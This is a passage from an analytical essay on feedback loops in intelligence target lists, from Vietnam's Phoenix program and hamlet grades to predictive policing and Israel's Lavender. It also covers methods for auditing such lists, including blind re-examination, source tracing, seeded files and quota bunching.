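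The Israeli military (IDF) has since published some of its labels for individuals. Ben Kimon (2026), in *IDF names 170 slain Gaza ‘journalists’ it says served in Hamas*, reports that the IDF accused 118 of the 170 of belonging to Hamas and 49 of serving Islamic Jihad. In *The Press Files*, the IDF cites public information, captured documents and interrogations as evidence. Publishing names and evidence lets outsiders challenge a label, which Phoenix never allowed. But the IDF chose which 170 cases to present, so even if all of those labels were correct, they would not show how often it mislabels other people.

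### What newer methods can repair

*PUe* (2026) offers a partial remedy for the uneven reach of informants. It gives each labeled case a weight equal to one divided by its estimated chance of being labeled, then rescales the weights. In the hypothetical market town, where informants name 40 percent of members, each labeled person would count 2.5 times before rescaling. In the hamlets, where they name 5 percent, each would count 20 times. If every label were true, this would recover the real membership rates of 2 percent in the town and 10 percent in the hamlets.

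With the false denunciations included, the method gives 10 percent for the hamlets but about 4.5 percent for the town, more than double the true share. It corrects for members whom informants missed but counts everyone they named as a member. It also requires estimates of the chances of being labeled, which *PUe* acknowledges cannot be completely unbiased. To make these estimates in a war, an army would need a set of members it had found without its informants. The documents behind Israel's database might provide one if they are genuine and reasonably complete.

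*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that researchers can sometimes determine only a range of possible values when labels exist only for selected cases. For example, suppose a system lists 10,000 people, the army investigates 1,000 of them, and 600 turn out to be members. If nothing is known about the other 9,000, the precision of the whole list could be anywhere from 6 to 96 percent.

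Getting a single number requires two further assumptions. First, among people with the same recorded features, the decision to investigate must not depend on whether they are members. This fails if officers act on a tip that never entered the data. Second, every kind of person must have some chance of being investigated, which fails if nobody ever investigates people below the threshold. An army could meet both conditions by investigating a random sample of people regardless of their scores, provided that its investigators had evidence that could clear someone as well as incriminate him.

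## How arrests and strikes shape the next list

An army that investigates only the people on its list learns mainly about them, their contacts and the places where they live. This information then shapes the next list through up to four feedback loops. In the interrogation loop, a captive names other people. In the attention loop, patrols return to places that already appear in many records. In the behavior loop, people respond to arrests and strikes by hiding, changing their habits or joining the other side. In the retraining loop, engineers update a model using the results of its earlier selections.

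### Captives who name others

*The Tay Ninh PRU* (2007), about one of the paramilitary units that worked with Phoenix, describes how the interrogation loop started. Officials sent lists of suspects to the police, American special forces and the Provincial Reconnaissance Units. These forces went to the villages, tried to identify the suspects, and arrested or captured them for interrogation. Captives then named other people, whom analysts could add to the files.

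The list can grow quickly. The defector To Van Xiem gave details of 52 people, and if each of them had named another 52, the next round would have produced about 2,700 names.

Whether the list gets better or worse depends on who is in custody. Suppose that 80 percent of the people a real member names are also members, because he knows his comrades. An innocent captive guesses in order to satisfy his interrogators, and only 10 percent of the people he names are members. If *p* is the share of captives who are members, everyone gives the same number of names, and the authorities capture everyone named, then

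next *p* = 0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*).

The table starts with a group that is 90 percent members. In the last column, interrogators use other evidence about their captives to discard the statements of nine in ten innocent people and keep all the statements of members.

| Round of captures | Members, if every statement counts | Members, if interrogators discard most false captives' statements |
|---|---|---|
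| Start | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 73% | 79% |
| 2 | 61% | 78% |
| 3 | 53% | 78% |
| Long run | 33% | 78% |

The percentages are invented, but they show why a good first list is not enough. Real members sometimes name the wrong people, and those people then give much less reliable names.

### Searches that follow the records

In December 1968 the CIA reported that aggressive police work had often disrupted the VCI's attempts to rebuild in the major cities, but that intelligence and targeted operations were significantly weaker elsewhere. Douglass thinks that urban police were also more likely to document their arrests than less institutionalized forces. American and allied combat units reported few suspects to the national database, probably because they had their own reporting systems. The number of records from a place therefore partly reflected which forces worked there. An official who treated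 it as a measure of VCI strength would have sent more police to places that already had them.

Suppose two districts have equal numbers of underground members, but the first starts with 6 records and the second with 4. Every month a patrol goes to the district with more records, finds 10 members and adds them to the file. After a year the file has 126 records for the first district and 4 for the second, which suggests that 97 percent of the underground is in the first. Every new record is correct, but the file is misleading because the patrols never went to the second district.

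The formal result behind this example comes from *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), a study of software that tells police where to patrol. The paper models patrol decisions with an urn that holds one ball for each recorded crime in two neighborhoods, with a different color for each neighborhood. Each day the police draw a ball to decide where to go, then put it back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same color. This rule is milder than the one in the example, because the neighborhood with fewer records still gets some patrols.

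Even so, when the two neighborhoods have equal crime rates, the police never learn this. The long-run share of patrols settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting numbers. If the first neighborhood starts with 6 balls and the second with 4, the first neighborhood's share will end up between about 30 and 86 percent in 95 percent of cases. In about a quarter of cases, the second neighborhood ends up with most of the patrols, despite starting with fewer records.

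When the crime rates differ, the neighborhood with the higher rate eventually gets every patrol, but this can take a very long time. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10 and 11 percent, for which a proportional split would send about 52 percent of patrols to the second neighborhood. Their model implies that the total number of records would have to grow about 17-billion-fold before the second neighborhood's share rose from half to 90 percent. A small difference would therefore hardly matter during a war, unless commanders followed a more extreme rule, such as always going where there are the most records.

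Larger differences between areas have faster effects. The researchers simulated two areas of Oakland, California. One started with 609 recorded incidents and had an estimated 3.69 incidents of drug use a day, while the other started with 379 and had an estimated 2.82 a day. They deleted 1 percent of the records each round to imitate software that relies on recent data. Over 1,000 simulated days, the busier area's share of patrols approached 100 percent, although it had 57 percent of the drug use.

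Reports from residents reduce the problem, since people can call the police from a neighborhood that has no patrol. Ensign and colleagues stress that such reports do not remove the loop. But their formula implies that if reports and patrol finds had equal weight, the busier area would get about 60 percent of patrols, close to the correct 57 percent. This assumes that residents report crimes at the true rate wherever the police are. That probably wasn't true of Phoenix's informants, who needed an officer nearby to report to.

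### Correcting for where patrols looked

The standard correction, called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, divides the number of finds in each place by the chance that a patrol would go there. It uses the same idea as the weights for people whom informants were unlikely to name. The table shows 100 patrols split between two districts with equal membership, where each patrol finds 10 members.

| | Chance of a patrol | Patrols | Finds | Finds divided by chance |
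|---|---|---|---|---|
| District A | 90% | 90 | 900 | 1,000 |
| District B | 10% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

Ensign and colleagues get the same balance by discarding records before they reach the software. They would drop 90 percent of the finds from District A and 10 percent of those from District B, which leaves 90 from each. This method doesn't require changing the software.

The correction cannot repair the 126-to-4 file, because it would have to divide by the smaller district's chance of a patrol, which was zero. It is also unreliable when the chance is very small. If a district has a 1 percent chance of a patrol each month, there is an 89 percent chance that nobody goes there all year, and if one patrol does go, its 10 finds count as 1,000. The method also fails if a commander chooses districts on hunches, because then nobody knows the chances. To use it, an army would have to send some patrols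 at random.

The correction also treats every find as true. If soldiers record 10 villagers as members wherever they go, the corrected figures will show equal membership everywhere, whatever the real numbers are. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when recorded crime no longer tracks actual crime.

### A hamlet score that guided bombing

The best evidence from Vietnam of a feedback loop involving a computer score comes from the Hamlet Evaluation System, which rated each hamlet's security. In 1967, American district advisers began grading hamlets from A to E, based on their own judgment. Two studies the next year found that the grades did not always match conditions, so the United States hired a consulting firm to design a more objective version. From July 1969, advisers answered 169 questions about security, politics and the economy, some monthly and some quarterly.

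Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, reconstructed how the computer turned the answers into a grade. It sorted most of the questions into 19 groups. For each group it began by treating the five grades as equally likely, then applied Bayes' rule, which revises probabilities in the light of new evidence. After a single answer, the rule gives

P(grade | answer) = P(answer | grade) / sum of P(answer | grade) over all five grades.

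Suppose an adviser reports that the Viet Cong collected taxes in a hamlet, and that the chance of this is 5 percent in a hamlet graded A, 10 percent in a B, 30 percent in a C, 60 percent in a D and 80 percent in an E. These add up to 185, so the chance that the hamlet is an E is 80/185, or 43 percent. The computer gave 5 points for an A, down to 1 for an E, and averaged the points, weighted by the chance of each grade. The average here is 1.92, which it would round to 2, a D.

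It then combined the rounded scores two or three at a time until it had one grade for the hamlet. To combine two, it averaged them and rounded down. A hamlet with scores of 4.7 and 4.49 would get a 5 and a 4, which average 4.5 and round down to 4, a B. If the second score had been 4.5, the hamlet would have been an A.

The probabilities came from a survey of field officers, whose answers varied widely. The designers threw out the most extreme answers and averaged the rest, so any exact cutoff was close to arbitrary.

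Planners saw only a hamlet's final grade, which they considered alongside factors such as enemy movements and the position of friendly troops. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to current intelligence, and corps commanders planned most attacks in advance under a quota. As the air war grew, the military cut back the detailed questions planners had to answer before assigning an attack.

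The rounding created something close to an experiment. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets whose unrounded scores fell just below a cutoff with hamlets just above it. The advisers did not know the probabilities and never saw the unrounded scores, so they could hardly have pushed a hamlet across a cutoff on purpose. Before the computer issued the grades, the two groups had similar levels of bombing and Viet Cong activity.

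In the next quarter, being just below a cutoff raised the share of months with air or artillery strikes near people's homes by 5.4 percentage points, compared with an average of 28 percent. In the 1969 pilot, when the computer calculated grades but nobody sent them to planners, the grades had no detectable effect on bombing. This is strong evidence that the printed grades caused the increase.

The approximate monthly chances of a strike show where the grades mattered.

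| Cutoff | Share of hamlets studied | Just above | Just below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 35% | 5% | 10% |
| B or C | 46% | 25% | 30% |
| C or D | 16% | 50% | 50% |
| D or E | 3% | 55% | nearly 75% |

### What the bombing did to security

Bombing made the hamlets less secure. Dell and Querubin estimate that going from no bombing to the average amount raised the chance of an active Viet Cong guerrilla squad in the village by 27 percentage points, the chance of attacks on local forces, officials or civilians by 9 points, and the chance that the VCI was active by 25 points. The last estimate has a margin of error from about 6 to 45 points, but bombing influenced by one computer system was probably strengthening the organization that Phoenix was trying to dismantle.

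A hamlet that narrowly missed an A was bombed more, and the Viet Cong became more active there. Advisers recorded this activity, which lowered the hamlet's score the next quarter and made further bombing more likely.

Most of these outcomes come from the questionnaire that produced the grades, so biased answers could distort both the outcomes and the grades. Dell and Querubin therefore checked other sources. Military records show more American ground operations and attacks near the bombed hamlets over time, although the grades had not affected ground operations in the first quarter. In separate opinion surveys, people in hamlets just below a cutoff reported more Viet Cong terrorism, though the surveys covered few hamlets near a cutoff. The study also provides little evidence about strikes based on detailed intelligence, because planners would have ordered those regardless of the grade.

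In *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (2011), Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas used a different method and reached a similar conclusion about bombing. They followed more than 10,000 hamlets from July to December 1969. Among the hamlets that the Viet Cong fully controlled in July, 74 percent of those bombed in September were still under full Viet Cong control in December, compared with 51 percent of those not bombed.

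This comparison is weaker, because planners may have bombed the places where the Viet Cong were strongest. As a statistical correction, the study uses earlier Viet Cong activity to predict bombing, but Dell and Querubin object that earlier activity probably affects later control directly. The study period also falls within the pilot, so the results are evidence about the effects of bombing but not of the new grades.

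Kocher and colleagues explain why bombing could help the rebels it was meant to hurt. If a government can tell rebels from everyone else, a villager can stay safe by keeping out of the rebellion. Bombing a whole area removes much of the advantage of staying out, and joining the rebels may even offer some protection.

Bombardment does not always have this effect. The political scientist Jason Lyall found that random Russian shelling of villages in Chechnya reduced insurgent attacks. Kocher and colleagues suggest that Chechen fighters depended more on their local communities, which could press them to stop, while the Viet Cong could draw on a national organization. They also point out that fewer attacks may not mean weaker rebels, since rebels who fully control a village have little reason to attack it.

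### Evidence about named people

The evidence for a feedback loop is weaker for Phoenix's lists of named people than for the hamlet grades, which rated places. About half of the people Phoenix neutralized were on no recorded blacklist, and most had not been the specific target of an operation. Many captures may therefore have had no connection to earlier ones.

Some figures suggest a closer connection between arrests and later targeting. Staff recorded the district centers' role in 42,549 neutralizations, and by Douglass's counts, the centers supplied information for or directed 77 percent of them. Much of that information may have come from earlier captives, but the records do not show its source, and staff had an obvious reason to credit their own centers.

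A researcher could look for the loop directly, starting with To Van Xiem's interrogation report. The database continued for well over a year after his interrogation, so matching the 52 people he described with later entries by job, place and age might show how many the authorities then caught. Even a large number would be hard to interpret without knowing how many they would have caught anyway.

Some evidence also suggests that false accusations could drive people to join the Viet Cong. RAND interviewed about 2,400 Viet Cong defectors and prisoners between 1964 and 1968. According to Dell and Querubin, those who had volunteered were more likely than forced recruits to report grievances against the government, and a common grievance was that it had falsely accused them. Most of these interviews predated Phoenix, and defectors and prisoners may not have been typical members. But if a wrongly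 listed man joined the Viet Cong because of the accusation, later evidence would make the original listing look correct.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Researchers use the term performative prediction for predictions that influence the events they are about. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which engineers fit a model to data and the model's use then changes the data. The predictions can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) argues that a model's predictions are performative whenever they concern people.

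The hamlet grades show why a self-fulfilling prediction is hard to catch. Suppose guerrillas have a 20 percent chance of becoming active in a hamlet that nobody bombs. Planners bomb more heavily when a forecast of guerrilla activity is higher, and the bombing raises the chance by 0.6 times the forecast. An accurate forecast *p* must then satisfy

*p* = 0.2 + 0.6*p*,

so *p* is 50 percent. A forecast of 50 percent would be exactly right, and it would also be the reason the risk was 50 percent and not 20. A forecast of zero would be wrong, but the hamlet would be much safer.

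*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate predictions can always be made efficiently, no matter how they affect events, but that these predictions are often undesirable. An army that tested its hamlet forecasts only against what happened next could therefore find them accurate and never notice the harm they caused.

A signal used to identify militants becomes less reliable when they change their behavior to avoid it. Suppose 2 percent of a population are militants, and 40 percent of militants and 1 percent of other people change phones often. About 45 percent of frequent phone changers are then militants. If militants learn that the army watches for this and only 10 percent of them keep doing it, the figure drops to 17 percent. Everyone else goes on changing phones for the usual reasons, so a larger share of the people flagged are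 innocent.

### Models that learn from their own selections

Retraining can spread a mistake much further than a patrol can, but it can also correct one. Suppose a model lists 100 civil defense workers because their communications resemble those of militants, and only five of the workers are militants. If investigators establish the truth about all 100, the new training data will contain 95 counterexamples, and the next model should give civil defense workers lower scores.

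If the army kills the 100 people and staff record 95 percent of the non-militants as militants by default, the data will instead show about 95 militants. A model retrained on those records would probably give higher scores to civil defense workers throughout the territory, even in places with no arrests or strikes. More of them would then go on the list, and if staff kept recording people the same way, the next set of labels would seem to confirm the pattern.

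*Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes the field's aim as finding algorithms whose models work well on the data those models bring about. This standard is risky for targeting when staff label the dead as militants by default.

It is not publicly known whether engineers retrained Lavender on people it had selected. The NSA's slides on its courier search do not show the agency feeding its model's results back into the model.

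### When a loop improves the list

Defenders of this kind of intelligence work can reply that some feedback loops are useful. A captured cadre who names his superior may be worth more than many sweeps. The CIA recommended Robert Thompson's method of confronting prisoners with what was on file, a method meant to work better as earlier prisoners added to that file. Patrols may also return to a district because it really has more members.

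Predictions can also change behavior for the better. *When Predictions Shape Reality* gives the example of predicting that someone will have a medical condition so that doctors can prevent it. Similarly, a warning that guerrillas will attack a village might lead the government to protect it, and the attack might never come.

These are good reasons not to treat every loop as a fault. A loop tends to improve a list when someone checks the outcomes against independent evidence and corrects the records before using them again. That evidence must be able to show that a listed person is not a member, and it must not come from people repeating what they learned from the list. Without such a check, correct and incorrect captures both add names, and nobody can tell which names to trust.

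A genuine party membership roll that soldiers captured in a base would meet this condition. The analysts' "order of battle" chart would not, because it was part of the government's own file. A confession obtained by Thompson's method would also fail, because the prisoner would already know what his interrogators believed.

Interrogators could avoid some of this by withholding part of the file from prisoners. If a prisoner described a meeting place that only a member would know, and nobody had mentioned it to him, his account would be good evidence that he was a member. But it would not show that he was telling the truth about everyone he named.

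## Auditing nominations one by one

An army seldom comes across evidence that could clear a wrongly listed person, so an auditor has to look for it name by name. The most similar systems with published audits are terrorist watchlists and police gang databases, which also list people as members of groups that keep their membership secret. Their auditors mostly checked the paperwork. Four other audit designs come closer to testing whether the right people are listed: blind re-examination, source tracing, seeded files and samples from outside the list.

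### Published audits of watchlists and gang databases

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009) covers the names the FBI put forward for the main US watchlist. The California State Auditor's *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016) covers a gang database shared by police forces across the state. Two newer audits cover similar databases: the Texas State Auditor's Office's *Follow-up Audit on the Department of Public Safety's Texas Gang Intelligence Database* (2025) and the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD ("OIG-NYPD") Reviews NYPD's* (2025).

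| System | What the auditors examined | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| FBI watchlist nominations | 216 terrorism investigations | In 15%, the FBI had failed to nominate at least one subject |
| California gang database | 100 people and 563 recorded reasons for listing them | 13% of the people and 23% of the reasons lacked adequate support |
| Texas gang database | All 65,832 records | 10.9% had gone more than five years without the required review |
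| New York gang database | 531 people | Some officers had named themselves as independent sources |

None of these percentages is the share of people wrongly listed. The California auditors checked whether an agency's files contained the evidence it had cited, and they accepted whatever officers had written about tattoos, clothes and gang neighborhoods. Their count of failures could therefore include real gang members whose paperwork was missing and leave out innocent people whose files contained the cited evidence.

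Checking the paperwork still exposed many errors. The California database listed 42 people as having been less than a year old when police entered them, 28 of them for "admitting to being gang members". The Sonoma County sheriff's office listed one man partly because he had supposedly admitted membership in a jail interview. According to the interview record, he had denied being a current member and asked not to be housed with the gang. The only reason the auditors could support was that an officer had seen him in the garage of a house that a documented gang member had left.

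The auditors also questioned why possessing ammunition counted as a gang offense. A Sonoma official replied that "possession of ammunition by a gang member is a gang crime". But police were using the offense as evidence that the man was a gang member.

The FBI often failed to remove people from the list. About 35 percent of the 68,669 identities it had supplied were tied to cases with no current terrorism designation. Many of these people had belonged on the list at first, but the FBI should have removed them after closing their cases, and one stayed on for nearly five years. Courthouse News reported that a later audit found much improvement, although the FBI still took about 78 days to remove people who were not under investigation and no longer seemed a threat.

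A computer can easily search every record for some mistakes, such as impossible dates. In Texas, a wrong date would have kept one record in the database until the year 3003. The journalist Mick Dumke found 15 people in Chicago's gang records who were supposedly over 100 years old. But this kind of search will miss most innocent people on a list, because their dates will be plausible.

### Blind re-examination of a random sample

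An auditor from outside the targeting unit tests the names by picking nominations at random and giving each to two analysts who had no part in making it. The analysts receive enough details to identify the person, but not the software's score, the earlier verdict or each other's opinion. They gather fresh evidence and write down "member", "non-member" or "cannot tell" before they discuss the case. The auditor mixes in files on people who were never nominated, so the analysts cannot assume that everyone they review was nominated. The analysts should finish before anyone acts on the name, because their review could prevent a wrongful attack and because soldiers may label a dead man a militant by default.

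The sample can be fairly small. If *e* is the error rate and *n* the number of cases, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is

1.96 × √(*e*(1 − *e*)/*n*).

With an error rate of 10 percent, a sample of 384 cases gives a margin of error of 3 percentage points. If the analysts find no errors in 300 cases, the true rate is probably below about 1 percent, because a list with a 1 percent error rate would produce 300 clean cases only about one time in 20. The sample size needed hardly depends on the length of the list, so a list of 37,000 names needs about the same sample as a list of 10,000.

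An overall error rate can hide large differences between score bands, so the auditor must split the sample by score. In the earlier worked example with a threshold of 2, the error rate was 18 percent among people who scored above 3, but 81 percent among those who scored between 2 and 2.5. Drawing 384 names from each of the three score bands would estimate each band's error rate to within 5 percentage points and would require 1,152 cases. The auditor must then weight each band's rate by its share of the list to get the overall rate.

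The date matters for the same reason. If 5 percent of names are wrong for eleven months and 40 percent are wrong in the twelfth, when commanders demand more targets, the average for the year is about 8 percent, which might be judged acceptable. A sample of 384 spread evenly over the year would include 32 names a month, and the analysts would expect to find about 13 errors in the bad month and one or two in each of the others.

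The results also have to arrive in time. The LA Local (2026) reported that an audit of 300 traffic stops from 2023, part of a review of the Los Angeles police gang unit, did not reach the city's police commissioners until September 2026. One commissioner complained that "we really don't know what things look like today". An army can change a model's threshold in an afternoon, so it would need to draw a new sample and report the results every week or month.

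The main drawback is the skilled labor required. If two analysts each spend a day on every case, 1,152 cases would occupy about ten people for a year. Commanders would also have to wait for the sampled names, and they would be most tempted to skip the wait when they most wanted targets.

### When nobody knows the truth

A serious objection to these audits is that, if nobody can establish who belongs to an underground movement, a second analyst's verdict is only another opinion. Re-examination then measures only whether the analysts agree, and two analysts who rely on the same misleading phone contacts can agree every time and both be wrong.

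Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because when one analyst answers "member" and the other "non-member", one of them must be wrong. If they disagree in this way on 20 percent of cases, their average error rate over the whole sample is at least 10 percent. Blind re-examination can therefore prove that a process is unreliable, though not that it is reliable.

Results from a crime laboratory in Houston show why analysts should record their first opinions. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman et al., 2019) describes 40 cases in which a second firearms examiner worked without seeing the first examiner's notes, which examiners can normally see. The two examiners reached different conclusions in eight cases. Some of these disagreements may have been between a firm answer and "inconclusive", so they were not necessarily errors.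 All eight pairs agreed after discussion, so a record of only their final conclusions would have shown perfect agreement.

Evidence from outside the army's files can be a better check on a nomination than a second opinion. A comrade captured later may describe the person before interrogators mention him. Soldiers may find a membership roll or a pay list, and the movement's archives may open after the war. Families can say where a man worked and who carried his phone, and an employer or a clinic may confirm their account.

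These sources have their own biases. A membership roll can show that someone belonged, but his absence from it means little unless the roll is complete. During a war, a family has good reason to deny that a dead son was a fighter. If his side wins and pays pensions to the relatives of its dead, the family may have reason to claim he was. It helps to collect such testimony early, as the Jesuit center did in Colombia.

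An auditor should record each verdict with the evidence available at the time and revisit it when better evidence appears. Many cases will still remain unresolved, and the resolved ones may not be representative, because a salaried official is more likely to appear in captured records than a part-time courier.

For people whom the movement may have forced to help it, probably no document would settle the question.

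### Tracing reports to their origin

A file with five documents may have only two sources. A man's file might hold a police report, a military report, an entry on a chart of the underground, a defector's statement and a high software score. The police and the army heard the story from the same informant, and an analyst copied the chart entry from the police report. The score is high because the man often calls a neighbor, whom the same informant also named. The phone records prove that he made the calls, but the calls look suspicious only because the informant named the neighbor. The defector is the only other source.

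An auditor traces each document back to the person who saw or heard something, or to the device that recorded it, then counts the separate origins and reapplies the agency's own rule. For a software score, engineers also remove everything the informant supplied, including any labels the model learned from, and recalculate the score. If the new score falls below the threshold, the original was not independent support.

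This matters because repeated reports can make an innocent person hundreds of times as likely to meet a three-source rule. The police databases show how loosely officials can read such a rule. In New York, one route into the gang database requires two "independent and reliable" sources. The New York City Department of Investigation found that a few officers had listed themselves as one of the two sources for their own nominations. Many sources gave only a boilerplate statement that they had conferred with an intelligence officer and knew the person to be a gang member. The NYPD's guidance counted its own precinct, intelligence and detective staff as independent sources, so two officers who had read the same bulletin could apparently have satisfied the rule. The NYPD has since agreed to require a substantive explanation from each source.

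In California, 8 of the 11 entries that cited a reliable informant lacked adequate support. One Los Angeles file mentioned no informant. According to the California State Auditor, an official there said that the reliable source "would be the officer making the determination".

Source tracing catches repetition, but it will miss a shared rumor unless the auditor can find out where each informant heard it. It also cannot show that a single source is wrong, and it may cast doubt on a real member whom only one informant could identify.

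The greatest practical difficulty is that intelligence agencies keep their informants' names secret, often from each other. A trusted custodian could give each informant one code number that all the agencies use, and auditors could then count the codes without learning who the informants were.

### Seeded files

Auditors can also test the review with files they know should be rejected. They write files on fictitious people, or take the files of real people whose innocence they have established and change the names and addresses. They mix these files in with the ordinary nominations and count how many pass review.

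Airports have used a version of this for years. Software inserts stored images of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray pictures of passengers' bags, and the screener learns straight away whether he caught them. Under EU rules, screeners who catch too few must retrain. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that screeners at one European airport caught 88 percent of the false threats, while earlier studies gave figures of about 80 to 90 percent.

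These rates may overstate how well screeners detect real threats, because a screener may catch a test image only by noticing that it is badly placed. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the test images, and by their ratings 34 percent contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

In undercover tests in the United States, by contrast, government testers got weapons or fake explosives through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, ABC News reported in 2015. The figure came from officials briefed on the tests, and Roth (2015), the Homeland Security inspector general, told Congress that the results of his office's latest round were classified. The undercover tests covered the whole checkpoint, including its equipment and procedures (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2015), whereas projected images test only whether a screener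 spots something on a screen.

The same applies to target lists. A seeded file given to the last reviewer tests only that reviewer. To test the whole process, auditors would have to invent informants' reports and phone records and feed them in at the start, which is much harder to do convincingly.

The Houston laboratory shows that such a program can run for years. From September 2015 to the end of 2018, its quality staff submitted 973 fake cases, and analysts completed 901 of them. Its aim by 2018 was for fake cases to equal 5 percent of each section's normal work. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a program like this needs at least two full-time staff.

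Analysts recognized only 51 of the completed cases as tests, sometimes because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer. The laboratory gave a coffee-shop gift card to anyone who spotted a fake and charged a dollar for a wrong guess. It used the analysts' feedback to make later fakes more convincing.

*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports no false matches and no false exclusions in 51 fake firearms cases. The laboratory rated all 901 results satisfactory, but not all of them were correct. By the paper's counts, examiners answered "inconclusive" in 225 of the 529 comparisons that had a definite right answer, or 43 percent. (The paper gives 40.3 percent, apparently because its total includes 29 items that were unfit for comparison.) The laboratory accepts "inconclusive" when the marks are poor, and it deliberately made some cases difficult.

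The examiners found it much harder to rule out a match than to confirm one. They were inconclusive in 74 percent of comparisons between items from different guns, but in only 31 percent when the items came from the same gun. Target reviewers may also find it harder to clear people than to confirm them as targets. An auditor should therefore decide in advance how to score "cannot tell", and should count the review as failed if that answer leaves an innocent person, planted as a test, on the list.

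Seeded files can also improve the results of blind re-examination. They supply a number that was missing from the Israeli check of Lavender's names, namely how often the checkers confirm someone who isn't a member. Let *C* be the share of real nominations that the analysts confirm, *h* the share of seeded members they confirm and *q* the share of seeded innocents they confirm. Then

true precision = (*C* − *q*) / (*h* − *q*).

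Suppose auditors confirm 70 percent of the nominations, 90 percent of the seeded members and 50 percent of the seeded innocents. The precision of the list is then (0.7 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5), or 50 percent, which is lower than the 70 percent confirmation rate.

The formula works only if the seeded files are as hard to judge as the real ones. Innocent people end up on a list because something about them looks suspicious, and auditors may not be able to reproduce that in the seeded files. If the analysts would confirm 60 percent of the real innocents on the list, precision is only 33 percent.

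Seeding can also change what reviewers look for. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T among shapes like an L. People tend to miss targets that seldom appear, and only one display in ten contained a T. The students found more of these rare Ts when the researchers added test displays that always contained a T and told them afterwards where it was. But when there were two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each kind appeared in the test displays.

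Reviewing target lists is more complicated, but the same thing could happen. If most seeded files concern civil defense workers, reviewers may learn to catch those and still miss a man using a militant's old phone. Results on the seeded files would then make the review look better than it was.

### Preventing action against a seeded file

A test file must never lead to an attack. A Slovak police exercise in January 2010 shows how test material can be left in place by mistake. To test a sniffer dog at Poprad airport, police hid real explosives in the bag of an unsuspecting passenger. The dog found them, but an officer forgot to take them out, and the passenger flew to Dublin and carried them to his flat. According to RTÉ, the Slovak border police chief said that Poprad had warned Dublin airport during the flight and that the Irish had failed to find the explosives. Cameron reported for DW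 that Irish police briefly arrested the man. The Slovak Spectator (2010) reported that Slovakia then banned putting real explosives in travelers' luggage.

An army would therefore need a block that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The weapons-planning system should automatically reject any order involving a seeded name, phone number or set of coordinates, and staff outside the targeting unit should control the blocklist. A fictitious name alone is not enough protection, because real people may live at the address in the file.

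The block must also cover every system that receives a copy. The US watchlist center sends its list to other government databases every night, and some allies receive it too. If someone put a seeded name on such a list, border guards could be looking for the person the next day. The Houston laboratory avoided a similar problem by keeping its fake DNA profiles out of the national database and its fake fingerprints out of the state and federal ones. Engineers would likewise have to keep seeded files out of a model's training data.

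### Sampling people outside the list

Auditors cannot find people the software missed by re-examining the names on its list. To find them, auditors have to randomly sample people who scored below the threshold and investigate them as thoroughly as those on the list.

The FBI audit is the nearest published precedent. The inspector general's staff started from terrorism investigations instead of the watchlist, which let them find 35 subjects whom the FBI should have nominated but had not. But everyone in their sample already had an FBI case, so they could not have found a terrorist whom the FBI had never investigated.

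Sampling a whole population takes a lot of work because members are so rare. The table applies it to the earlier example of a million adults, with the threshold at 2.

| Score | People | Members | Members expected in a sample of 384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more (on the list) | 36,100 | 13,800 | 147 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 46,200 | 3,000 | 25 |
| Below 1.5 | 917,700 | 3,200 | 1 |

About half of the members missing from the list score just below the threshold, where a modest sample would find some of them, and the rest are scattered among more than 900,000 people. Even if auditors investigated 300 of those people and found no members, the group could still contain as many as about 9,000. It makes sense to concentrate on scores near the threshold, but auditors should also take some cases from the very bottom, because members who never use a phone might be there and the model would otherwise never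 be trained on them.

An outside sample also shows how many innocent people resemble those on the list. Sharing a chat group with a known militant may look damning in a single file, but it looks much less damning if a quarter of the neighborhood also shares one.

An auditor can also use random outsiders to test the analysts, which partly answers the objection that nobody knows the truth. Suppose the armed group includes at most 2 percent of the people below the threshold. If analysts who do not know where the files came from confirm 20 percent of a random sample of those people as members, about nine in ten of the confirmations must be wrong. The auditor needs only a rough upper limit on the size of the group to show this, not the truth about any one person.

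The drawback is that someone has to investigate people nobody suspects, perhaps by reading their messages or questioning their neighbors. Analysts who wrongly confirm listed people will wrongly confirm some of these people too, so an audit could add innocent names to the list it was meant to check. To prevent this, the army could forbid auditors to pass any names from the outside sample to the targeting staff. It would then have to leave alone the few real members the auditors found.

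## Auditing totals and outcomes, and who could do it

Sampling individual files takes months of skilled work, but other tests need only monthly totals, dates and computer logs. Although these tests cannot identify which names are wrong, they can show that an office's numbers follow its goals or rules more closely than they follow enemy activity.

### Results that pile up at the quota

An office that has found seven people and has a quota of eight has a reason to find one more. If many offices do this, their reports will contain too few totals of seven and too many of eight, a pattern economists call bunching.

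Phoenix's 1969 goal of 1,800 a month, divided among 217 district offices, comes to about eight each. Suppose every office has a quota of eight and really finds eight people a month on average, with random variation. About 14 percent of monthly reports should list exactly seven people, and another 14 percent exactly eight. The offices would file 2,604 reports a year. The last column shows what happens if a quarter of the offices that are one short add a name.

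| Monthly result | Reports with no padding | Reports with some padding |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly seven | about 364 | about 273 |
| Exactly eight | about 364 | about 455 |

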